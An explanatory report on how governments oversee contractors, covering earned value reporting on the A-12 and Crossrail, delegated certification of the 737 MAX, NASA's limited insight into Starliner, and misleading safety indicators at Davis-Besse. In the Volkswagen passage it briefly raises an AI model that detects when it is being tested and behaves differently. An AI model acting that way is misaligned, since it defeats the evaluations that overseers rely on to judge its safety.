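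GAO reported that one of those investments, a Census data collection programme, had since integrated earned value into its management, reversed its poor trend and, by July 2010, beaten its cost target by about $5 million. The Department of Veterans Affairs concluded that another, its programme to modernise health records, was badly planned and managed, and cancelled it. The Department of Agriculture made no recognisable improvement to a third, its farm programme system. Earned value seems to help when managers act on it, although managers who use it well may also be better at running projects generally.

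NASA had found it hard to persuade its managers to do so. GAO's *Earned Value Management Implementation across Major Spaceflight Projects Is Uneven* (2012) reviewed ten of the agency's major projects and judged their earned value data fully reliable for only three. Only four had formal reviews to check the systems producing the data. NASA officials told GAO that the agency's culture valued solving scientific and engineering problems more than monitoring cost and schedule, and that the agency had too few people who could analyse the figures.

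### Checking the contractor's system

An agency cannot recalculate 100,000 budgets every month, so the Pentagon mostly checks the system that produces the reports. The Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA) decides whether a contractor's earned value system meets an industry standard, EIA-748, and then monitors whether it still does, a process called surveillance. Contractors must give the government access to the records it needs for these checks.

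DCMA also uses 14 measures to look for signs of a bad schedule. One is the share of remaining tasks that lack links to the tasks that must come before and after them, which under the guideline should be no more than 5 percent. A task without these links can slip without appearing to delay anything else. Other measures cover missed tasks, impossible dates and fixed deadlines that stop the schedule from moving when work runs late. GAO's *DOD Defense Contract Management Agency* explains that DCMA uses the thresholds as a starting point for analysis, so missing one is not automatically a violation.

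If the contracting officer finds a material weakness in a contractor's system, meaning a flaw that creates a reasonable possibility that a serious misstatement will go unnoticed, the contractor has 30 days to respond. After a final finding, it has 45 days to fix the weakness or submit an acceptable plan for doing so. The officer must disapprove the system if the weakness affects any of the 16 guidelines that the Pentagon considers high-risk, and must then withhold payments if the contract has a clause allowing it.

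Surveillance has some large gaps. DCMA checks only the work in the contract, so it would not notice if the government had forgotten to order something essential. It checks whether the contractor has analysed the risks to its schedule only if the contract requires this. It can also approve a system that accurately processes overly generous estimates of progress.

Because accurate figures are useless if nobody acts on them, GAO's *Auditing EVM Systems and Data* tests whether managers use the data to make decisions, as well as whether the data are comprehensive and accurate. The most notorious case of failed earned value reporting in the United States would have fallen short mainly on managers' use of the data.

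### The A-12: accurate figures that senior officials discounted

In January 1988 the US Navy hired General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas to develop the A-12, a stealth bomber that would fly from aircraft carriers. The contract had a ceiling price of $4.8 billion, and the companies had to pay any costs above it.

Debbie D'Angelo became the programme's lead cost analyst that August. She calculated a range of estimates from the contractors' monthly reports and gave them to the programme manager, Captain Lawrence Elberfeld, who had to report to senior Pentagon officials every quarter. A teaching case from IMA, an association of management accountants, describes how their figures diverged.

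| Period in 1989 | D'Angelo's estimate of final cost | Elberfeld's official report |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the year | $4.575 billion, or about $5 billion at worst | $4.12 billion (February) |
| Spring | About $5 billion | $4.415 billion (May) |
| Summer | Over $5 billion | Unchanged (August) |

Her office's practice made it easier to ignore her. Her written reports gave a single figure based on the cumulative cost index, which is close to the lowest defensible estimate. She supplied the higher estimates separately. Her supervisor told the Navy's later inquiry that this gave the programme manager "maximum flexibility in representing his program". Elberfeld told the inquiry he had other information suggesting the contractors' performance would improve.

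Other people came close to finding out. Tom Hafer, a Pentagon budget analyst, visited McDonnell Douglas in August 1989 and found that it had finished less than half of the tooling it needed to start production. He concluded that the A-12 was at least two years late and would exceed the ceiling by at least $500 million. D'Angelo had orders not to discuss her data with him, so she only nodded slightly when he described his conclusions. The Pentagon's comptroller withdrew Hafer's draft after Elberfeld and others opposed it. Later, an analyst reviewing the programme for the Secretary of Defense asked D'Angelo whether other estimates existed. She said yes but did not offer them, and the analyst did not ask to see them.

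Secrecy made this easier. The A-12 was so highly classified that the Pentagon office that normally analysed contractors' cost data had no access to the programme. According to Aviation Week (1990), the Navy left the A-12 out of a routine performance report to headquarters because the software for preparing the report was on a mainframe in a building without security clearance.

The office finally got access on 26 March 1990. Its head, Gary Christle, almost immediately warned that costs would exceed the ceiling by at least $1 billion, as his colleague Abba (2026) recalled in *The A-12 Cost Overrun*. Christensen published the programme's figures for April 1990, which show why Christle could be so confident so quickly:

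- Planned value was $2.080 billion, earned value $1.491 billion and actual cost $1.950 billion.
- The cost index was therefore 0.76 and the schedule index 0.72.
- The total budget was $4.046 billion, and the contractors estimated a final cost of $4.4 billion.

The work already done had cost $459 million more than its budget, yet the contractors forecast a final overrun of only $354 million. The project was 37 percent complete, so they were in effect predicting that the remaining work would come in $105 million under budget. Applying the standard formulas to the same data gives a final cost between $5.3 billion and $6.6 billion.

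John Betti, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, heard Christle's estimate on 4 April and telephoned the contractors nine days later. General Dynamics told him that costs might exceed the ceiling by $100 million to $300 million, but that the companies could absorb the excess. McDonnell Douglas told him that costs would stay below the ceiling. Betti believed them over Christle, whom he considered "a new kid on the block" on the A-12. On 26 April the Secretary of Defense, Dick Cheney, told Congress that the programme should continue and seemed reasonably well handled.

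On 1 June the contractors admitted that they would exceed the ceiling by more than they could absorb, that the first flight would be significantly late and that the aircraft would not meet some of its specifications. Cheney cancelled the programme on 7 January 1991. By then the Navy expected a final cost of $7.5 billion and the contractors expected $5.4 billion, according to GAO's *Naval Aviation*. The two sides were already disputing who owed what, so each had a financial interest in its estimate, but even the lower estimate was well above the ceiling.

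Abba reported that the Navy's inquiry found the contractors' control systems excellent and the analysts' warnings correct, but that managers had not relied on them. One admiral had suppressed the bad news to help the programme win approval. Some caution is appropriate because Abba worked for Christle, who served on the inquiry and drafted parts of its report. But the contractors' admission in June supports the finding.

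The contractors also deserve some of the blame. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down*, the inquiry concluded that they saw their variances growing but did not alert the Navy in time. Their monthly figures showed signs of trouble, but their forecasts and their assurances to Betti contradicted those figures.

Betti had some excuse, since Christle had seen the data for only a few days and knew little about the aircraft, but Christle's argument did not depend on that knowledge. The Pentagon's inspector general suggested that Betti should have made the Navy or the contractors show what was wrong with Christle's data or method, the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported. They would have had to explain how a team getting 76 cents' worth of work per dollar was about to start getting more than a dollar's worth.

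Betti resigned, and the Navy censured Elberfeld and two admirals. D'Angelo and Hafer, who had been right, received lower performance ratings, according to congressional investigators whom IMA cited. Lowering their ratings would discourage other analysts from speaking up.

GAO's *Defense Contracting* found that the officials who approved progress payments had not routinely used the most timely signs of overruns. New Pentagon guidance after the A-12 told them to use cost and performance data in quarterly assessments and annual payment reviews, but not in monthly payment reviews. Abba credited the wider reforms with better cost control and pointed to an overrun of only 5.5 percent across the 115 largest defence contracts in April 2000. But those contracts were on average only 60 percent complete, and the figure cannot separate the effect of better reporting from that of other changes in the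 1990s.

### Crossrail: nearly complete for years

Crossrail, now called the Elizabeth line, is a railway that runs east to west under London. Crossrail Ltd, a subsidiary of the city's transport authority, built it for that authority and the UK government. The central section was due to open in December 2018. In early 2018 the company described the project as more than 90 percent complete, but on 31 August it announced a delay to autumn 2019. The central section opened on 24 May 2022, almost three and a half years late, and the cost rose from a planned £14.8 billion to nearly £19 billion.

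The claim to be 90 percent complete may well have been reasonable as a measure of the work done. Crossrail had finished boring its tunnels in 2015, and tunnels account for a large share of the cost of an underground railway. But passengers could not use the line until the stations were ready and the trains, signals, power and communications all worked together. Much of the trouble was in getting these systems to work together, and having the tunnels dug did little to speed that up. An electrical failure in November 2017 delayed the start of train testing, and there was less time for testing because contractors were still fitting out the tunnels.

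Earned value is particularly poor at warning of delays near the end of a project. The schedule index divides the value of finished work by the value of the work planned by that date, and both equal the total budget once the project is over. Even a project that finishes ten years late ends with an index of 1. If a project has finished 95 percent of its work by the planned opening date, the index is 0.95, whether the remaining 5 percent will take a month or four years. At that stage, an agency learns much more from a list of the tasks that must be done in sequence before opening, and how long each will take.

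Britain's National Audit Office found in *Completing Crossrail* (2019), its report on the railway's delay, that Crossrail Ltd had never had a sufficiently detailed plan against which to track the whole programme. The company had kept the December 2018 opening date by compressing the schedule and doing construction and testing at the same time. This made the plan look achievable for longer, but each delay in construction also disrupted testing. The project's sponsors had an independent construction monitor, so they did not depend entirely on the company's reports.

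The A-12's monthly data pointed clearly to an overrun, but senior officials chose to believe something else. With more discipline in acting on reports, the Pentagon might have faced the overrun months sooner. Officials in London needed a different report on Crossrail, because the headline measure of progress was little guide to the opening date and the plan that should have filled that gap was inadequate.

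### The current US rules

The American rules have recently become lighter. The Department of Defense now requires earned value systems that comply with EIA-748 on cost-reimbursement and incentive contracts worth at least $50 million. For those worth at least $100 million, the government itself must have determined that the system complies. Below $50 million, earned value is optional, but officials who use it must document their reasons.

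The codified regulation could easily mislead readers, because as of May DFARS's *234.201 Policy* (2026) still had the old thresholds of $20 million and $50 million, which the February rules replace in practice. The change is also smaller than it looks, because the $100 million threshold for compliance reviews dates from a 2015 memo, according to Humphreys & Associates' *Revitalizing Earned Value Management Systems (EVMS)*. The main change in February was therefore to exempt contracts between $20 million and $50 million from mandatory earned value. Humphreys & Associates sells advice on earned value and has an interest in its survival, but its account of the thresholds matches the official text.

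Civilian agencies have kept the basic requirement too. A 2025 rewrite of the general federal procurement rules deleted much of the guidance on major systems but still requires earned value for major development projects, according to the law firm Sheppard Mullin. Humphreys & Associates reported that NASA adopted the Pentagon's thresholds in June 2025. It also said that the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the American nuclear weapons complex, now has contractors assess their own earned value systems. The agency checks those systems against a list, examines data and interviews staff. It requires formal certification only for projects costing more than $300 million.

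The industry standard also changed in February 2026, when a new edition reduced its 32 guidelines to 27. The Pentagon's rules from the same month still refer to guidelines by the old numbers, up to 32, so the two will have to be reconciled.

Fewer requirements may improve the remaining reports if contractors and officials use the time they save to understand the figures. GAO's reviews found many agencies that produced earned value data without using them well. But officials will lose an early warning on contracts of $20 million to $50 million, which no longer require earned value, unless they choose to keep it, and it is too soon to know how many will.

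The Pentagon largely exempts two types of contract from its earned value requirement, whatever their size. It discourages earned value on firm-fixed-price contracts and makes officials get a waiver before using it. However, the Navy never received its A-12 aircraft, even though that contract had a price ceiling. The department also exempts contracts that are primarily for software. Software plans change often, so a detailed baseline may quickly become obsolete, but the exemption would probably cover most contracts to develop AI systems.

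## How much of the work the government sees for itself

Fixed-price contracts usually come without earned value reports, and a regulator may have no contract with the company at all. An agency in either position can send its own people to inspect the work, ask for the company's data, or let the company's employees do the checking. Two Boeing projects went badly wrong when agencies saw little of the work for themselves. The FAA let Boeing's staff do much of the checking on the 737 MAX airliner, and NASA had only a limited view of Boeing's work on the Starliner capsule.

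### From resident inspectors to the company's word

NASA's engineers distinguish insight, which only lets them see a company's work and data, from oversight, which is the power to direct the work or to approve it before it continues. This is narrower than the ordinary meaning of oversight, which covers everything a government does to supervise a project. An official with insight can read the results of a thruster test and object to them, but needs oversight to order another test.

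Under delegation, the company's own employees make findings on the government's behalf. For example, an employee might decide that a wing meets the FAA's strength rules, and the FAA would then rely on that decision. The table begins with the arrangement in which the government sees the most work for itself.

| Arrangement | Who examines the work | What the government can do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
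| Resident inspection | Government staff based at the site | Watch the work daily and act on violations | US nuclear power plants |
| Oversight (narrow sense) | Government staff, at agreed points | Approve, reject or order changes | NASA's Space Launch System |
| Insight | Government staff who read the company's data | Ask questions and refuse the finished product | Starliner |
| Delegation | Company employees acting for the government | Review their findings and withdraw their authority | The 737 MAX |
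| Reliance on self-reports | The company | Accept or question the report | A monthly report that nobody checks on site |

Most agencies, including NASA, mix these arrangements. SpaceQ (2026) reported that NASA officials said the agency owns much of the design of the Space Launch System, a Moon rocket, and supervises that rocket's subcontractors more directly than Starliner's.

Seeing the work is also different from having power over it. NASA could always have refused to put astronauts on Starliner, but a veto does little good if the agency does not know enough to use it. Embedded evaluators at AI companies could have the opposite problem if they see a great deal but cannot stop anything.

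### The 737 MAX: company staff acting for the regulator

The FAA must find that an aircraft design meets its safety rules before airlines can fly the aircraft. The agency has let private individuals make some of these findings for decades, and since 2009 Boeing has had a standing unit of employees who do so. Boeing pays them, but they act for the FAA. The unit had about 1,500 members, and the FAA office that supervised Boeing had around 45 staff.

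The process starts with certification plans, each of which sets out how Boeing will show that one part of the aircraft complies. The FAA chooses which plans its own engineers will handle. For the rest, Boeing's engineers do the tests and analysis, and a member of the unit decides whether the results satisfy the rules. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA had delegated 28 of 87 plans for the MAX at first, and 79 of 91 by November 2016.

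Delegating more as a project goes on can be sensible, because the FAA learns which parts are routine. But somebody has to tell the FAA if one of those parts stops being routine, as a piece of flight-control software called MCAS did on the MAX.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. MCAS compensated by moving part of the tail to push the nose down. Boeing originally designed it to work only at high speed and to move the tail by at most about 0.6 degrees at a time. In March 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to about 2.5 degrees. The software could act repeatedly, and it relied on a single sensor.

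The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. A Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed less than five months later, killing 157 (JURIST, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020). In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but not all of its staff knew that Boeing had changed it in 2016. The inspector general found that flight-test staff knew about the change, while key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training did not. Boeing had not sent the FAA any certification documents detailing the change. On the day Boeing approved the new design, its chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed.

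In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and he judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that at least four Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA knew about this test and that none of them told the FAA. In a November 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of respondents in this role said they perceived "undue pressure".

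The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote that report, accused Boeing of a "culture of concealment" and the FAA of "grossly insufficient oversight". *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says* (Levin, 2020) likewise described engineering failures, deception by the company and significant errors by the government. In 2021, a second report from the inspector general found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

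It is less clear how much of this was deliberate. In January 2021, Boeing admitted in a settlement with prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA officials responsible for training. A jury acquitted one of the two pilots, Boeing's chief technical pilot, in March 2022.

Delegation explains only part of what went wrong. The FAA itself made the decision about pilot training, and got it wrong because its officials lacked information that Boeing had. The FAA also let the MAX keep flying after the first crash, although its analysts had estimated in December 2018 that the fleet could have as many as 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime without a software fix. So even if the FAA had delegated none of the certification plans, it might have made the same mistakes unless Boeing had told it more and it had acted on what it learned.

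### What Congress and the FAA changed

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The law kept delegation but put conditions on it:

- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including those that can move an aircraft's controls without a command from the pilot.
- The FAA approves the employees who will act for it, and assigns its own advisers to them.
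- Supervisors may not interfere with those employees' work for the FAA.
- The FAA must check the assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates findings that depend on them.

These conditions fit the MAX case closely. Under the last, for example, an FAA engineer would have had to ask why Boeing expected pilots to respond within four seconds. But the law did not change who pays the employees. In February 2024, an expert panel ordered by Congress reported that Boeing's reorganisation of its unit had made retaliation harder, but managers could still retaliate through decisions about salaries and layoffs.

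The FAA had separately limited what Boeing could do in its factories. Each new aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly. The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue these certificates for the MAX in November 2019 and for the larger 787 in 2022. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a MAX 9 in flight because workers had left out the bolts meant to hold it. The FAA then sent more inspectors into the factories and limited Boeing to building 38 MAX aircraft a month.

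The FAA has since restored some of Boeing's authority. In May 2025 it renewed Boeing's general delegation for three years. That September it let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates again for some MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing and the FAA taking alternate weeks. In October it raised the production limit to 42 a month. Alternating weeks let the FAA compare its inspectors' findings with Boeing's, provided the two groups inspect similar aircraft. If Boeing's inspectors found defects at a much lower rate, that would be a reason to investigate.

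### Starliner: a limited view under a fixed price

In 2014 NASA awarded Boeing and SpaceX fixed-price contracts to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. Including flights that NASA could order later, the contracts were worth $4.2 billion to Boeing and $2.6 billion to SpaceX. The companies would own their capsules, and NASA would buy rides on them.

Starliner had trouble on every flight before it carried anyone. In December 2019 an error in the capsule's clock led it to fire its thrusters too much and enter the wrong orbit, and ten thrusters failed, according to NASASpaceflight (2026). Before the planned second flight in August 2021, 13 of 24 propellant valves stuck shut. The flight took place in May 2022 and mostly went well, but three thrusters failed. Jared Isaacman, who became NASA's administrator in December 2025, said the investigations of these flights often stopped at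 the immediate cause or accepted a problem as unexplained.

On 5 June 2024 Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams took off in the Starliner capsule for a test flight of eight to fourteen days. As they approached the space station, five thrusters failed and the capsule could no longer move towards it. Controllers got four of the thrusters working again, and Starliner docked. NASA brought it back empty that September, and another thruster failed on the way down. Investigators concluded that any crew on board would have died if the last backup for that thruster had also failed. Wilmore and Williams came home on SpaceX's Crew Dragon in March 2025, after 286 days in space.

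NASA chartered an independent investigation in February 2025 and published the findings a year later. The Space Review's *We failed them* explained that the team conducted 66 interviews and identified three root causes, none purely technical. NASA had taken a "hands-off approach" early in the programme and never learned enough about the spacecraft. Boeing's systems engineering was inadequate, so its thrusters operated outside the range it had qualified them for. The programme's managers wanted two successful providers so much that they accepted more risk.

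#### What NASA could not see and what it did not use

Some of NASA's ignorance about Starliner came from rules it had agreed to. Zimmerman's *NASA on Starliner* quotes the investigators, who wrote that under the agreement and its guiding documents, NASA teams "were prohibited from providing feedback during key design phases". The teams also could not require Boeing to resolve the comments they did submit. NASA and Boeing learned only shortly before the crewed flight that the engines Starliner needed to leave orbit lacked the required level of backup, a flaw that had existed since early in the design.

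NASA also ignored some of what it could see, so better access would not have been enough. Tests before the 2019 flight had shown that the thrusters might get hotter than their qualification limits. Thrusters then failed on both uncrewed flights. The investigators wrote that NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight "without resolving the core thermal qualification issues".

NASA had a limited contractual right to see Boeing's data from flight simulator training but did not exercise it, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's June 2026 report, *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*. As a result, NASA did not fully analyse the failures that occurred in the simulator.

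The schedule made it harder to pause and investigate. During the five years before the crewed flight, the programme spent 41 months within six months of a planned launch. An eight-month thruster test always seems too long when the launch is four months away, even if the launch then slips by two years.

Once Starliner was in orbit, some of the people involved felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. This matters a great deal when the evidence is ambiguous, because if nobody can explain why a thruster failed, nobody can show whether it will fail again. An agency that has only insight can easily end up with the wrong default, because the company proposes what to do next and the agency has to find an objection. NASA's veto did eventually work, when it refused to bring the astronauts home on Starliner.

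Isaacman blamed Boeing, but he wrote to NASA's staff that much of the responsibility was the agency's own: "We accepted the vehicle. We launched the crew." Boeing said it had made substantial progress on corrective actions and cultural changes, but did not respond to his criticism of its leadership.

Isaacman's account may be somewhat biased, because he was criticising his predecessors' decisions and had flown twice on Crew Dragon as a private astronaut. NASA also redacted much of the technical section, partly at Boeing's direction. But the inspector general, who does not report to the programme's managers, independently found that NASA had been overconfident in Boeing and had accepted unrealistic schedules.

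#### Twenty-one months to call it a mishap

NASA's most serious category of accident, a Type A mishap, includes the loss of a crewed spacecraft, damage and mission costs of at least $2 million, and an unexpected loss of controlled flight (with some exceptions). NASA put Starliner's flight in this category only in February 2026. Isaacman said the cost had exceeded the threshold by a factor of 100. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) interpreted this as $200 million.

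The label matters because a Type A mishap requires an independent investigation. Without that label, NASA at first allowed the Commercial Crew Program, which had managed Starliner, to investigate itself. Wattles (2026), in *NASA designates botched Boeing Starliner test flight a 'Type A mishap'*, reported that Isaacman called this "inconsistent with NASA safety culture". Charlie Precourt, a member of NASA's safety panel, argued that declaring a mishap soon after docking would also have made it much clearer who should decide how the astronauts got home.

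The inspector general attributed the 21-month delay to ambiguous reporting rules, while Isaacman said that concern for the programme's reputation had influenced the decision. Both explanations could be true, since ambiguous rules let worried managers choose how to apply them. NASA may not have known the full cost at first, but it knew about the crew's temporary loss of control of the capsule on the day it happened.

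The Type A mishap category is very broad. It also includes the wheels-up landing of a NASA research aircraft, which injured nobody. Wattles described the Starliner flight as "in league with" the shuttle disasters that killed astronauts, but Isaacman specifically said he did not mean to compare them.

### Crew Dragon under the same programme

SpaceX developed Crew Dragon under the same programme and the same kind of contract, for less money. Like Boeing, it had agreed to be ready by 2017 and missed the date, and a Crew Dragon capsule exploded during a ground test in April 2019. But NASA certified Crew Dragon in 2020. By February 2026, SpaceX had launched 13 crews for NASA and seven private ones, according to Spaceflight Now's *Independent report sharply criticizes NASA management, Boeing for troubled Starliner flight* (2026).

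Zimmerman, who writes a blog in favour of private spaceflight, concludes that "freedom isn't the problem here. Boeing is." He thinks NASA should stop buying from bad companies, and that closer supervision would punish good ones as well. He is right at least that fixed-price contracts with limited oversight don't always lead to unsafe spacecraft, since Crew Dragon was developed under one and did not fail.

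NASA did not treat SpaceX and Boeing the same. In July 2020 Steve Stich, who managed the programme, told reporters that NASA had probably spent more time on SpaceX's newer approach and not enough on Boeing's more traditional one. The inspector general similarly traced NASA's overconfidence in Boeing to the company's long experience and its use of components that had already flown. NASA may therefore have watched SpaceX more closely, although Boeing turned out to need it more. SpaceX had also been flying a cargo version of Dragon to the station since 2012, which gave NASA years of flight evidence from a related capsule.

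With only two companies to compare, nobody can separate the effects of better engineering, closer attention and earlier flights. The comparison does suggest that how NASA used its contracts mattered more than their form. Under its existing contract, NASA could have asked for the simulator data or refused to accept the thruster risk. But the ban on feedback was part of the contract's form, and it applied early in the design, when changes are cheapest.

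Zimmerman's remedy also requires NASA to know which companies are bad. In 2014, NASA trusted Boeing more and awarded it the larger contract. A buyer can learn from experience when failures destroy only cargo, but learning that way with astronauts on board would be much worse. NASA has now decided that Starliner's next flight will carry no crew.

Doubts about these contracts extend beyond Boeing. NASA's inspector general praised the agency's contracting approach for its lunar landers but raised concerns about crew safety, including whether SpaceX's Starship would meet a requirement for manual control, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS, Raises Concerns*. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* reported that NASA's safety panel has asked for clearer criteria on when the agency should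 make a system, manage its development or buy it. Isaacman has responded by rebuilding NASA's engineering workforce. *NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope* reported that Starliner's helium leaks and thruster failures were still unresolved in March 2026.

### The argument for delegation

Supporters of delegation usually appeal to expertise, scale and cost. Their argument also depends on the honesty of the company's staff and on the government's ability to notice when that fails. Laid out in full, it has five premises:

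- The company's engineers understand the product better than officials do.
- The government cannot hire enough qualified people to check everything.
- Letting the company's staff do the checking costs less, even after counting the failures it allows.
- Those staff will report a problem when doing so hurts their employer.
- If they do not, the government will find out in time.

The claim that companies understand their products better than the government does is mostly right. Boeing's test pilot discovered the danger of a slow response to MCAS six years before the first crash, and an FAA official is unlikely to have found it sooner. But companies do not always understand their own products. The missing backup in Starliner's engines went unnoticed for years, and people at Boeing who each knew part of the story about MCAS did not combine what they knew.

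The claim about scale holds up almost entirely. In March 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that doing all the certification work itself would take the agency about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. He was defending his agency's practice, so the estimate may be high. But even a tenth of those employees would be over twenty times the staff of the office that supervised Boeing. The government would also have to recruit many of the engineers from the companies it regulates.

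It is harder to say whether delegation is cheaper overall. The MAX crashes killed 346 people and cost Boeing billions of dollars, and Boeing has absorbed more than $2 billion in extra costs on Starliner. But no US airline passenger died in an accident between February 2009 and April 2018, while the FAA was delegating most of its certification work. That record cannot show that delegation made flying safe, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that delegation is reckless. Boeing's losses do weaken the related argument that companies with so much to lose can safely supervise themselves, because Boeing had an enormous amount to lose on both projects.

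The assumption of honesty is the weakest. It could fail at Boeing without any employee lying. The four who knew about the simulator test might each have thought that it was someone else's job to report it, or that Boeing had since dealt with the problem. Most worries come to nothing, so an employee who stays silent usually turns out to have been right, while one who raises a false alarm annoys colleagues and delays the project. One person told Starliner investigators, "I stopped speaking up because I knew I would be dismissed." Legal protection for employees who speak up helps, but it does little about the ordinary wish to get along with colleagues.

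Both cases also show that the government may not find out in time. The FAA understood MCAS properly only after 189 people had died, and NASA launched a crew on Starliner without certifying its thrusters or confirming that it understood them. As with other kinds of performance-based oversight, an agency that delegates can lose the expertise it needs to recognise a strange answer. This is the most practical objection to delegation, since an agency could fix the problem for a small fraction of what it would cost to do everything itself. Its own engineers could make a few of the hardest findings in every project, along with any that rest on new technology or on guesses about how people will behave, and the company could make routine ones, such as the strength of the seat bolts.

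## Safety indicators and the hazards they miss

An agency that can check only a few things often uses safety indicators to choose which ones. These are statistics that a company reports regularly, such as the number of injuries, leaks or emergency shutdowns. They are harder to interpret than reports of progress because safety is the absence of accidents, and the worst accidents are so rare that even a badly run plant can go many years without one.

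### What a clean record can show

Suppose an engineer tests a valve 300 times and it never sticks. If the valve's true chance of sticking on each test is p, the chance of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, so statisticians call 3/n the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. After 300 clean tests, the bound is 1 percent, because a valve that sticks more often than that would pass all 300 tests less than 5 percent of the time.

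If the valve must fail no more than once in a million uses, this bound is 10,000 times too high. The engineer would need about three million tests without a failure to bring the bound down to the target. A valve that fails once in a thousand uses is a thousand times worse than required, yet it would pass all 300 tests about 74 percent of the time.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose the engineer tested ten valves 30 times each, and valves stick only because of a manufacturing defect that shows up on the first test. Then the other 29 tests of each valve add no information, and the engineer has only ten independent trials. The upper bound on the share of defective valves is about 26 percent.

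The other assumption is that the test conditions match those of actual use. It failed for Starliner, whose thrusters operated outside the range for which Boeing had qualified them. Volkswagen deliberately made it false by selling diesel cars with software that recognised the standard laboratory emissions test, partly from the movement of the steering wheel. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on real roads. More laboratory tests would not have revealed it, because the cars would have kept passing. The US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company in September 2015. An AI model that can detect when it is being tested would create a similar problem, which a later section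 covers.

### Counting harm and checking safeguards

Disasters are too rare to be a useful measure of safety, so companies and regulators track other indicators. An outcome indicator counts harm or failures that have already happened, such as injuries, spills and unplanned shutdowns. A safeguard indicator measures the condition of protections against harm, such as the share of relief valves tested on time. Safety specialists often call these lagging and leading indicators.

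Safeguard indicators supply much more data than accident counts. A refinery might have one major explosion in thirty years, but it tests relief valves often, so a decline in testing shows up quickly. However, these indicators help only if they track the right safeguards, and a company may count a check as done when a worker has only ticked a box.

Safety indicators become less reliable when rewards or penalties depend on them. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good guide once people use it as a target. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who described the problem in monetary policy in the 1970s. Suppose a refinery pays its managers a bonus for keeping injuries low. They can earn it by making work safer, as the company intended, but also by discouraging workers from reporting injuries or by spending money on handrails that they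 would otherwise have spent on pipes. Even if nobody lies and injuries really fall, the injury rate becomes a worse guide to the chance of an explosion.

### Davis-Besse: green ratings and a hole in the reactor lid

In April 2000 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, began rating them by colour. Green meant acceptable performance, while white, yellow and red meant increasingly serious problems. The NRC based the ratings on its own inspections and on indicators that the plants reported, including how much coolant leaked from the reactor. According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), FirstEnergy's Davis-Besse plant in Ohio received only green ratings until March 2002, when the company found a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid of the reactor vessel.

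The lid was a steel cap six inches thick that helped to hold in the hot, pressurised water around the nuclear fuel. Some of the tubes that passed through it had cracked, and water containing boric acid leaked out and ate a hole in the steel, probably over several years. At the bottom of the hole, only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick remained. It was not designed to hold the pressure, and it had started to bulge and crack. If it had burst and the backup systems had failed too, the core would probably have melted. The NRC's preliminary estimate was that the lid would have lasted another 2 to 13 months.

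The leakage indicator gave no warning because the limit was far too high to detect this hazard. The NRC allowed up to one gallon per minute of leakage from unidentified sources, a limit it had set in 1973 to suit the measuring technology of the time. FirstEnergy later estimated that the tube beside the hole had leaked 0.025 gallons per minute, a fortieth of the limit. The NRC banned any leak through the vessel itself, but it could not easily enforce the ban without knowing where the water came from.

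The trend in leakage was more informative than the limit. Before mid-1998, unidentified leakage was about 0.06 gallons per minute or less. It then rose as high as 0.8, mostly because of a faulty relief valve. FirstEnergy repaired the valve in 1999, but leakage afterwards still ran between 0.15 and 0.25, at least two and a half times its old level. That increase indicated an unexplained leak, but leakage was still within the limit, which was the measure the NRC used.

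There was also plenty of physical evidence. FirstEnergy had seldom needed to clean the air coolers in the reactor building, but it cleaned boric acid off them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. Acid clogged the radiation monitors hundreds of times, and their filters collected rust particles. The company made cleaning the coolers a routine task, and NRC inspectors called the filter problem a "distraction to plant personnel". The NRC was relying on the company to recognise when a problem was no longer routine, as the FAA relied on Boeing when it delegated certification.

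The NRC had two inspectors based at the plant. A FirstEnergy official said he had shown one of them photographs of rust-coloured acid on the lid in 2000. The inspector did not remember this, but said he would not have thought the photographs significant, because he did not know what the rust might mean.

The green ratings led the NRC to consider FirstEnergy a good performer, so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions, which made it less likely to find anything that would change the ratings. The new system also limited inspection reports to issues of more than minor significance. Earlier reports had mentioned leakage, acid and rust, but those issued after the spring of 2000 did not.

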